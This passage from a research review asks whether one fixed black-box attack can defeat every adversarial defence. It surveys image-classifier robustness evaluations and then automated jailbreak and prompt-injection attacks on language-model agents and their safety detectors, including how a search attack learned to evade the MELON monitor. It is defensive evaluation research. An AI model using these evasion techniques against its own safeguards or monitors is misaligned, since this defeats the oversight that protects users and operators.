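Croce and Hein used the same AutoAttack settings for every deterministic model, dataset and norm, so the user supplies only the model and the perturbation bound. It therefore belongs in the earlier table's row for a fixed algorithm with fixed settings. But AutoAttack is not a black-box attack, because three of its four components need the model's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service from outside could run only the fourth, Square Attack.

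Croce and Hein chose these components after seeing most of the defences. They chose the targeted variants after comparing targeted and untargeted attacks on 45 of the 49 models. The setting of 0.8 had already worked for Square Attack on two of the nine MNIST models. They used the same choices for every model, so they did not tune the attack to each defence, but these choices may make the results on the 49 models slightly better than on new ones.

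### Results on 49 models

The 49 models are deterministic classifiers from recent papers on defences, 36 of them for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack brought all but one below the accuracy that the designers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception was a difference of 0.03 points, on a model whose designers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. (AutoAttack also beat the reported figures for all the randomised defences that Croce and Hein tried, in a mode made for them.)

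Square Attack did much less well by itself. The paper's tables show it lowering accuracy below the reported figure on 16 of the 49 models, although the text gives 17. The 16 are all nine MNIST models and seven of the other 40. Even a small reduction counts towards this total. AutoAttack cut the reported accuracy of 13 models by more than 10 points, and Square Attack alone did so for only two of them.

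These rows show how widely the results vary. All figures are robust accuracies.

| Defence | Designers' figure | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| Kernelised manifold mapping | 64.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Training for certificates | 96.38% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
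| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| ADP (networks trained to differ) | 30.4% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 33.38% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

On MNIST, the black-box Square Attack could have replaced the full set of four attacks, since its result was always within 0.2 points of all four combined. The network trained for certified robustness has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so no attack could improve on Square Attack's result by more than 0.65 points.

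Square Attack is less effective on CIFAR-10. Across the 25 models tested at 8/255, accuracy was a median of about 10 points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. For most adversarially trained models, the gap was between 6 and 11 points. Someone relying on Square Attack alone would have overestimated these models' robustness by a fairly consistent amount.

The defence by Xiao and colleagues is the clearest case for including a black-box attack. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The network's output therefore jumps as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide to the output beyond the next jump. FAB failed on every image, and the better of the two PGD versions left 32.34% accuracy. The black-box Square Attack left 20.44%. With twice the queries and ten runs, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so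 even the full AutoAttack bundle had overestimated this defence's robustness.

The defence by Chan and colleagues trains a network to have gradients that resemble images. Both versions of PGD fooled it almost every time, but FAB left it at 58.13% accuracy and Square Attack, the standard black-box attack, left it at 71.43%, the highest that Square Attack left any of the 25 models at 8/255. The same model ranks second to last by AutoAttack's measure. Chan and colleagues had reported only 15.5% accuracy, so in this case Square Attack was far less informative than their own test.

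The main text puts Square Attack's worst shortfall against the best single attack at 70 points, which fits the defence by Chan and colleagues, but the largest gap is in the appendix. On one version of ADP, at a bound of 0.02, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and a gradient attack left 0.01%. A score-based black-box attack can still break this kind of defence. In the rerun by Dong and colleagues, NATTACK cut an ADP model's accuracy to 2.4%, at the looser bound of 8/255 and with 20,000 queries per image instead of 5,000. Both differences favoured NATTACK, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better.

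PGD with the ratio loss had the mildest failures. It beat the reported figure on 45 models and was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy PGD was up to 89 points behind and FAB up to 59. An attack can therefore fail badly even with white-box access. Croce and Hein say AutoAttack is reliable because its component attacks are varied, so when one fails badly on a model, at least one of the others always works.

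### An attack that sees only labels

Square Attack needs the model's scores, while RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) needs only the model's labels. RayS users choose only the maximum number of queries.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether a failed image came close to working. RayS therefore picks a direction in which every colour value moves either up or down by the same amount, and measures how far the image has to move in that direction before its label changes. A shorter distance means a better direction, and the attack succeeds once the distance is within the bound.

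RayS starts with the direction that brightens every pixel value. It reverses the direction within one block of the image and submits the new image at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better at that distance, so RayS drops it after one query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. The one-query check avoids most of the queries that earlier label-only attacks used to measure bad directions. The blocks get smaller in stages, like Square Attack's patches.

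RayS fooled an undefended ImageNet network on 99.8% of images, with an average of 574 queries. The label-only version of the NES attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, but its task was harder because it had to make the network output a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

Chen and Gu also ran RayS on five defended CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 40,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. The table shows their results for four of these networks alongside AutoAttack's results from Croce and Hein. The margin attack is PGD with a loss based on the correct class's lead over the other classes, like Square Attack's. The two evaluations used nearly identical bounds but not exactly the same networks or images.

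| Defence | PGD | Margin attack | Square Attack | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% | 34.2% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 36.5% |

RayS was slightly weaker than the white-box attacks against TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. Against the other three defences, all reported to be more robust than TRADES, it beat both white-box attacks by 10 to 28 points. RayS used only the models' output labels, but it exposed weaknesses in these three defences that PGD had missed with full access to the weights.

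As the first section explained, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one only because the white-box attack was poor, and that was the case here. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of all three models by about 8 to 10 points more than RayS did, and PGD with the ratio loss did nearly as well as the full AutoAttack bundle. The RayS results correctly showed that these defences were weaker than TRADES, but still overestimated their robustness. Croce and colleagues make the same criticism of a public leaderboard based on RayS, where the accuracies tend to be too high even compared with the designers' own tests.

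The table also suggests that the choice of loss can matter more than access to gradients. Square Attack has no such access, but its results are within a point of the margin attack's on all four defences. PGD's results are likewise close to those of SignHunter, a black-box attack that uses cross-entropy. Chen and Gu argue that both losses can be misleading about how promising a failed image is. For instance, two images may give the correct class the same probability, but in one of them a single wrong class may be almost as probable. Distances avoid this ambiguity because the image nearer to a wrong label is the better one. This would explain how RayS could do better than Square Attack with less information.

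On TRADES, attacks with different search methods gave similar results. NATTACK left 55.8% accuracy in the rerun with 20,000 queries, RayS left 57.3% with 40,000, and Square Attack left 59.4% with 5,000. These figures are about 3 to 6 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. Several fixed black-box attacks therefore give a usable, though slightly high, estimate of robustness for a well-made adversarially trained network. Their results differ most on defences with distorted losses or gradients, which also most need an independent test.

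### Nine defences and a trained substitute

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences from 2018 or later with a different kind of black-box attack. They chose defences that work in different ways. Some transform the image before classifying it, some combine several networks, and one uses k-winners-take-all. Where possible, they used the same training data and basic network for all nine.

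The main attack by Mahmood and colleagues trains a substitute model on labels produced by the defended model, as Papernot and colleagues had done, but it uses some or all of the defence's real training images instead of synthetic ones. Mahmood and colleagues compare this attack with a version that keeps the images' original labels, so the substitute is the same for every defence.

They call the first version adaptive, but it is feedback-driven in the sense used here, because the substitute learns from the defended model's outputs, as NATTACK's distribution does. Its requirements differ from NATTACK's, however. Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 queries, but the attacker does this only once and can then attack any number of images. The attacker also needs the training data, which an outsider may not have. To measure how much this matters, Mahmood and colleagues repeated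 the attack with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 1% of the data.

Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. Mahmood and colleagues call such improvements marginal, although 25 points is a high cutoff for that term. They ran six white-box methods on the substitutes, so the result does not show that one attack defeats seven defences.

The study excluded query-only attacks such as RayS on the grounds that defenders can neutralise score-based attacks by masking gradients, and that label-based attacks may do poorly against randomised models, where a little input noise may be enough to stop them. If so, fixed query attacks have a weakness that substitute attacks partly avoid, since a substitute model can learn from noisy labels and has usable gradients of its own.

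### A leaderboard with entry rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. A fixed attack can rank defences fairly only if it works about equally well on all of them, so they excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models that give random answers, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. They write that no standard test for these models generalises well across techniques, and testers must use slow attacks tailored to each case.

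The rules define the class of defences, which the second section said a universal claim needs. They also limit the claim, because AutoAttack is reliable on a class from which the organisers excluded the kinds of defences most likely to defeat it. The organisers think these exclusions matter little, because uncertified defences that break the rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

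RobustBench does not treat AutoAttack's accuracy figure as final either. It flags entries for which the figure may be unreliable, and the organisers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against each entry. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, this differed from AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.06 points.

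In January 2022 the difference was still small, with no other attack lowering accuracy on any of the 45 leading entries more than 0.15 points below AutoAttack's result. This could mean that AutoAttack is close to the best possible attack on these models, or that few people had tried hard to beat it. Croce and colleagues note that an older site that relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks did not receive them often enough.

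### Ensembles built by a program

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, tried to beat AutoAttack on those 45 entries without tailoring anything to them. Their program, AutoAE, automatically builds a bundle of attacks from a pool of existing ones. It starts with an empty bundle and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per extra step. The bundle's success rate is guaranteed to be at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible with the same pool and number of steps, but only on the model used to build it.

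Liu and colleagues built one bundle for L-infinity bounds and one for L2, each against a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. These networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The researchers then ran both bundles unchanged on the 45 entries, including models for other datasets. This separates building from testing more cleanly than the AutoAttack evaluation did.

The bundles lowered the best known accuracy on 29 of the 45 entries, but by less than half a point on 26 of those 29. The three larger reductions were 3.28 points on an L2 model for CIFAR-10, and 1.44 and 0.60 points on two ImageNet models. AutoAE also matched or beat a rival program on 12 of 13 models, although that program had searched for a separate attack for each defence. All 13 differences were below 0.1 points, so this kind of per-defence tuning gained almost nothing within RobustBench's rules.

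One result seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues report that a bundle built specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 entry reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general bundle. The lower figure is hard to believe, because the special bundle contains four standard gradient attacks, and three of them are much like those the entry's designers had already used to get 66.56%. Unless someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence of a hidden flaw in the entry.

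AutoAE adds little to the case for black-box attacks, because its pool of attacks includes no black-box ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could also build bundles of black-box attacks, but all their tests used gradients.

### RobustBench in 2026

AutoAttack and RobustBench remain reference points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted and uses RobustBench accuracies to measure the robustness of 186 models. The largest group has 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most recent from 2024. The most robust model in this group keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the best model in the 2020 evaluation.

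Bunzel examines how much this robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 models classify 87.5% of these images correctly on average, 7.6 percentage points less than the same or similar networks achieve with ordinary training.

The newer robustness figures also need more caution than the older ones. The defences behind the 49 models in the 2020 evaluation were published before AutoAttack existed, so their designers could not have adjusted them to it. Anyone who has entered the leaderboard since could have run AutoAttack during development and kept whatever scored well. Croce and colleagues gave this possibility as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks on the entries.

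## Defences that a fixed black-box attack misses

The RobustBench organisers kept randomised models and some other kinds of defence off their leaderboard, partly because no standard attack worked reliably on them. Those defences are therefore the natural place to look for counterexamples to the claim that one black-box algorithm can beat all defences. Fixed attacks fail on some of them, for several reasons, but someone who knows how the defence works can usually get past it.

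### Random answers

Besides the 49 deterministic models, Croce and Hein tested several that give random answers. One of the widest gaps between Square Attack and a gradient attack was on JEM-10, which refines each image in ten noisy steps before classifying it. At 8/255, accuracy was 79.32% under Square Attack and 11.69% under the gradient attack. Noise played almost no part in the search, because Croce and Hein made the adversarial images on JEM-0, a version in which randomness has little influence, and reused them on JEM-10. On JEM-0, accuracy was 73.12% under Square Attack and 7.19% under the gradient attack, so Square Attack was already failing there for some reason other than noise.

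En5RN, an ensemble of five networks with noise added inside them, is a better test. Here both attacks averaged over 20 passes through the model. Accuracy fell from 82.39% on unaltered images to 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under the gradient attack. Square Attack therefore fooled the model on fewer than 5% of the images it normally gets right, and the gradient attack on about 41%. Accuracy under Square Attack was 33 points higher than under the full AutoAttack, compared with a gap of 6 to 11 points for most deterministic, adversarially trained models.

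Noise disrupts Square Attack because the attack keeps a new patch only if the correct class's measured lead over its nearest rival falls below the lowest value recorded so far. Suppose each reading of the lead has a random error with standard deviation $s$. Among 1,000 readings of equally good images, the lowest will typically be about $3.2s$ below the true value, so the record reflects a large random error rather than a better image. A later patch that really lowers the lead by $0.1s$ then has about a 0.08% chance of beating the record, which is barely higher than the 0.06% chance for a useless patch.

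Averaging 20 readings divides the error by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. In the same example, the useful patch now has about a 0.26% chance and the useless one still has 0.06%. But each proposal needs 20 queries instead of one, and halving the remaining error would take 80 queries per proposal.

Croce and Hein had to build this averaging into Square Attack for the randomised models. To save time, they also cut the attack from 5,000 proposed patches to 1,000, but with the averaging it could still use up to 20,000 queries per image, four times the usual number. Some of its failure on En5RN may come from trying fewer patches. They did not run FAB, another part of AutoAttack, on En5RN because it stops very close to the point where the label changes, so a little noise can change the label back.

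Chance errors, which may have inflated some of NATTACK's results, can be common in randomised models. For example, Tramèr and colleagues examined a generative classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

### Cleaning the image first

ME-Net discards a random selection of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers reported that it withstood the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues and the label-only attack of Brendel and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do badly against any randomised defence. They first reproduced the designers' white-box attack, which left 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random selections of pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. The accuracy of a version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training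 achieves alone on the same type of network.

They could not get accuracy much below 15% because training on damaged images had made the classifier itself slightly robust. It kept about 10% accuracy even without the cleaning step.

Slow cleaning also protects a model from query attacks by making each query take longer. One version of ME-Net needs about a second per image, so the 20,000 queries of the averaged Square Attack would take five and a half hours for each image. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net on only 1,000 images because of the computation required, and they list no Square Attack result for it.

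Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise. They add random noise to the image and then remove it over many steps, so they are random and slow. Estimates of their robustness have fallen as evaluations improved.

### Altered scores and remembered queries

Some defences keep the predicted label and change only the scores that the attacker sees. If a service rounds probabilities to whole percentages, a patch that lowers the correct class from 98.31% to 98.27% helps the attack, but the service reports 98% both times. Because the reported score doesn't improve, Square Attack discards the patch, as it does nearly every other, and never gets past its starting point.

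Such a defence removes no adversarial examples and leaves the true robust accuracy unchanged, because robust accuracy depends only on labels, which it does not change. A deterministic attack that uses only labels, such as RayS, would submit the same images and get the same replies with or without the defence. An attacker with the weights can skip the altered step. A score-based attack may also succeed if the rounding is fine enough. Tramèr and colleagues note that very fine rounding ruins the gradient but still allows an attacker to estimate it from the scores of two images a reasonable distance apart.

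Yao and colleagues measured how much such a defence can distort a test. They added JPEG compression and a "reverse sigmoid", a function that distorts the reported probabilities, to a classifier that kept 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 15.27%, even though they had extended the attack to handle steps that have no derivative. Their own program, A³, which can delete parts of a network while searching for an attack, removed the distortion and brought accuracy back down to 5.24%.

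A service can also keep a record of recent queries and block anyone who submits a series of near-duplicates, as most query attacks do. Later work showed that attackers could overcome such detection. Blocking these queries also leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before, so it doesn't protect against someone who prepares an image on a substitute model and submits it once.

### Rejecting suspicious images

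Detectors cause a different problem, because an attack must evade them as well as fool the classifier. A defence called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to each image and rejects it if the scores change too much. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the detector catches PGD because PGD's images make the classifier abnormally confident. It also catches attacks that look for the smallest change, because they stop abnormally close to the boundary between two labels.

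They therefore changed the attack's goal. They picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the original until its scores matched that image's. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

A score-based black-box attack could use the same objective, since it needs only the scores it is trying to match. NATTACK and Square Attack don't, because they stop as soon as the label is wrong. Neither attack incorporates knowledge of the detector, and more access would not provide it. AutoAttack has the same limitation, and Tramèr and colleagues say it cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

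### Does every defence need its own attack?

The detector and ME-Net are two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They give two arguments for their claim that such attacks cannot be automated.

An informal no-free-lunch theorem holds that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, Square Attack always starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, so a defender could easily make a model recognise such stripes and return the same scores whenever they appear. Square Attack would then learn nothing, but attacks that start differently would work as before. The theorem and the hidden regions discussed earlier both imply that no attack with a limited number of queries beats every conceivable defence. Most published defences, though, are not built to stop one particular algorithm.

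The other argument is the thirteen cases themselves. These five show how much the necessary changes varied.

| Defence | Weakness in the earlier test | Main change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ensemble diversity (ADP) | Stopped after 10 steps | More and larger steps, then a second attack | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable gradients | Removed the layers responsible, changed the loss | 57% | under 5% |
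| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Loss unsuited to the model | Aimed at the model's own class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged the results of failed attacks | Averaged gradients at every step | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Objective could rise without the attack succeeding | One target class at a time | 55% | 37% |

The bounds differ between rows, so the table does not show which defence is the most robust. The attack defeats mixup more completely than the result suggests, because the same network without the defence keeps 42.5%.

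Tramèr and colleagues sort their techniques into six themes, and no theme appears in more than seven of the thirteen attacks. This supports their conclusion that no single strategy would have been enough. But they deliberately chose varied defences, keeping only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. Such a selection will need more strategies than a typical sample. They also don't report running each finished attack on the other twelve defences, which would have tested the conclusion directly. The only fixed attack they compare with is AutoAttack, which had been run on four of the thirteen defences. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

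Black-box search also defeats more of the thirteen defences in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" than the argument suggests. The paper's attack on k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps as the image changes, estimated the slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0%, and to 0.16% on a version with adversarial training. In the rerun by Dong and colleagues, NATTACK, a similar method, reduced an ADP model's accuracy to 2.4%. One family of score-based searches therefore beats at least two of the thirteen, although up to two million perturbations per image is a very large budget.

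Existing techniques defeated all thirteen defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the strategies as similar.

A 2026 review of image defences still finds that adversarial training holds up, though not against kinds of change that were left out of the training. If known attack techniques are enough to defeat the defences, a program might be able to choose and combine them. The thirteen cases therefore show that no fixed attack available in early 2020 was enough for all of them, but not that such an attack is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues' prediction that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively goes further than their evidence.

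### A defence that passed the standard test

Four years later, a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" seemed to be an exception to the run of failures. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts the highest scores and then takes the third-highest remaining score for each class, so no single layer can dominate. The defence needs no adversarial training. Attacks on it produced changes to the image that looked like the target class, which is often a sign of real robustness.

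In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Each row after plain PGD adds something to the attack in the row before it.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
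| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the noise. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which required knowing that the defence used CrossMax and suspecting that it hid the gradient. The drop in the last row is nearly as large and required only persistence with standard settings.

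A simple check would have exposed the weak evaluation. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack to see whether it finds one. The designers' evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

Tailored attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. The defence's designer found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, which would be a useful precaution for any attack with several stages.

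### Programs that choose the attack

A³, a program by Yao and colleagues that searches over combinations of known attack parts, is the most direct test of whether tuning needs a person. It improved on AutoAttack mainly against the kinds of defence described above. On five leaderboard models with adversarial training, the two differed by less than 0.1 points. When Yao and colleagues added random rotation to another classifier, AutoAttack's randomised mode reduced robust accuracy to 22.29% and A³ reduced it to 13.45%. Against a detector by Stutz and colleagues, the figures were 77.64% for AutoAttack and 39.54% for A³. The attacks A³ chose for that detector included Square Attack with a different loss, so part of the gain came from retuning a black-box attack.

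Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with three hand-designed attacks missing from its library. The detector's designers had reached 31.6% by combining their own attack with black-box ones, and A³ reached 26.87% when it could use a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, A³ left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the hand-designed attack. On another detector it left 3.07%, compared with zero. A program can therefore do much of what the experts did, at least when their ideas are close to something in its library.

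The results depend heavily on computing time. On one k-winners-take-all network, at a bound of 4/255, A³ reduced accuracy to 63.56% under its usual time limit, which would have made the defence seem fairly strong. Accuracy fell to 17.70% when each attack could spend 30 seconds on an image. The longer search and attack together took about 64 hours on one graphics card.

### Agents that write the attack

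A³ chooses from parts that people have already programmed, whereas an AI agent can write new code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defences that way. The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable ones with public code, and got the defences from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be as easy to read as possible. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must alter the images within the usual bounds. The attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images, a looser standard than making the defence fail completely.

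Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. In the published version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 79% and 30% for the newer Claude Opus 4, and 87% and 37% for their best ensemble of agents. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so agents can probably do better now.

Much of the difficulty was in the software. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version of the paper records how far the agent got with the 51 real implementations:

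- It got 31 to run in the form an attack needs.
- It made 22 of those differentiable.
- A single gradient step worked on 13.
- A full attack with many steps succeeded on 11.

No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Where a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never worked out how to fix it. A query attack needs only to run the defence's code, without a gradient, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free search alone can break many defences. They did not report how many of the 51 defences a fixed black-box attack would have beaten.

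For language models, *Claudini* reports that agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods wrote white-box attacks that outperformed all of them, mostly by recombining known parts. This result fits those of A³ and weakens the argument that a person must do the tuning. It is not evidence for a fixed black-box attack, because the agents had the models' weights and spent many trials improving each algorithm.

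Automated attacks also fail against some defences. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates prompt injections to test the defences of AI agents, raised the attack success rate against one filter from 6.6% to 14.8% and roughly doubled it against another defence, but had little effect on two others, Progent and ROPE. Agents defended by Progent completed fewer than 7% of their ordinary tasks in that test, while ROPE reduced task completion much less. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, tried AutoDojo's attack in one setting and found that it barely improved on the original, unadapted attacks. *APEX* omits that setting from its reported results on the grounds that resisting such a weak attack is little evidence that a defence is robust.

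## One attack across many language-model safeguards

Researchers who test image defences have had AutoAttack as a common starting point since 2020. Jailbreak research had no equivalent in its first years. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers on automated jailbreaks used at least nine different test procedures and rarely compared the same attacks. They also found that changing the maximum length of the target model's response could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

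Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences under a single procedure and concluded that no attack or defence was uniformly effective, meaning roughly that every defence failed against at least one attack and no attack beat every defence. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The finding covers only attacks that existed in early 2024. It shows that those attacks were far from universal, but it doesn't rule out a universal attack.

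### Twelve defences and two automated attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported rates close to zero. Because the researchers chose the type of attack for each defence, their result supports the claim that every defence has some attack that beats it, but not that one attack beats them all.

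Their choices varied less than this suggests, however, because two automated attacks covered all 12 defences. They used the same automated search on the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. They used reinforcement learning on the other four, adding a gradient attack on one of them. The benchmark alone therefore predicts whether they used search or reinforcement learning.

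The reinforcement-learning attack, which trains a language model to write attacks, is tuned to each defence. Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring function for each defence and gave the attacking model the methods section of that defence's paper. The scoring also used the target's output probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal in full. With these advantages, the attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and against StruQ, a defence that trains models to ignore planted instructions.

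The search attack is much closer to a fixed algorithm. A language model repeatedly revises its earlier attempts based on how the target responded, using up to 800 queries per scenario, and the researchers did not tune the attack's settings. Where a defence included a detector, the attack also saw the detector's confidence score. The table shows the attack's success rates on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives results for a version of Llama 3.3 that its designers retrained to resist prompt injection, so even the first row of that column includes a defence.

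| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
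| PIGuard (detector) | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% |

Leaving aside GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard, one untuned search succeeded on at least 82% of scenarios in every combination, which is better evidence for the universal claim than the headline figure. The median successful search needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the combination.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. Adding a defence to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the attack's success rate by 1 to 29 percentage points, while switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini lowered it by 9 to 52 points. The PIGuard detector protected Gemini the most, but with it the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. PIGuard may therefore resist the attack partly because it raises so many false alarms.

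Nasr and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching add no robustness. The results for three of the models support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack succeeded 28 points less often with Spotlighting than without it. The researchers note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so some of that gap could be chance. They also expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

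The tests left out the kind of defence most likely to defeat the search. In a plan-then-execute defence such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing planted in that text can add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. As with a certified image classifier, there are few successful attacks to find. The protection also limits what the agent can do, since many useful tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do next.

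### What knowing the defence is worth

With MELON, researchers can directly measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, MELON flags that action as probably coming from planted text.

The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 without being told how the defence works. It had found, by chance, injections that took effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full details of the defence, it quickly learned to design such injections, and success rose to 95%, the figure in the table. On 80 scenarios, that is a rise from about 61 to 76, so the attack now succeeded in roughly four fifths of the cases it had missed with feedback alone.

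The gain might be smaller for other defences. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run, so telling the attacker about it removes more protection than explaining a detector would, for example. Results also vary so much between runs that a single comparison gives only a rough estimate of the gain.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with people. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and had tested the search on 29 of the same scenarios. For each of the 29, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%).

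The number of participants explains more of this gap than any studying of the defences, since participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. A scenario counted as broken if anybody broke it, and hundreds of people might try the same one, whereas the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a capable individual, but it lacked the variety of a crowd. Several independent runs would probably close part of the gap.

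The white-box attacks that AI agents wrote in *Claudini* give a rough idea of how much automated tuning can improve an attack. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens content for safety, the best of them succeeded on up to 80% of test requests, while no existing algorithm exceeded 50%. Some of that gain may come from better attacks in general rather than from fitting the target, because other algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked against Meta-SecAlign. *Claudini* argues that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against this kind of automated research.

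### Three candidates from 2026

Three newer black-box attacks come closer to being a single algorithm that works on every target. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* presents IHO as a step towards an AutoAttack for language models. In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present UNIATTACK, which combines elements of several known jailbreaks in a single message. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) introduce BPJ, the UK AI Security Institute's attack on the classifiers that companies place around their models.

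| Attack | What the attacker sees | Query budget | What changes for a new target |
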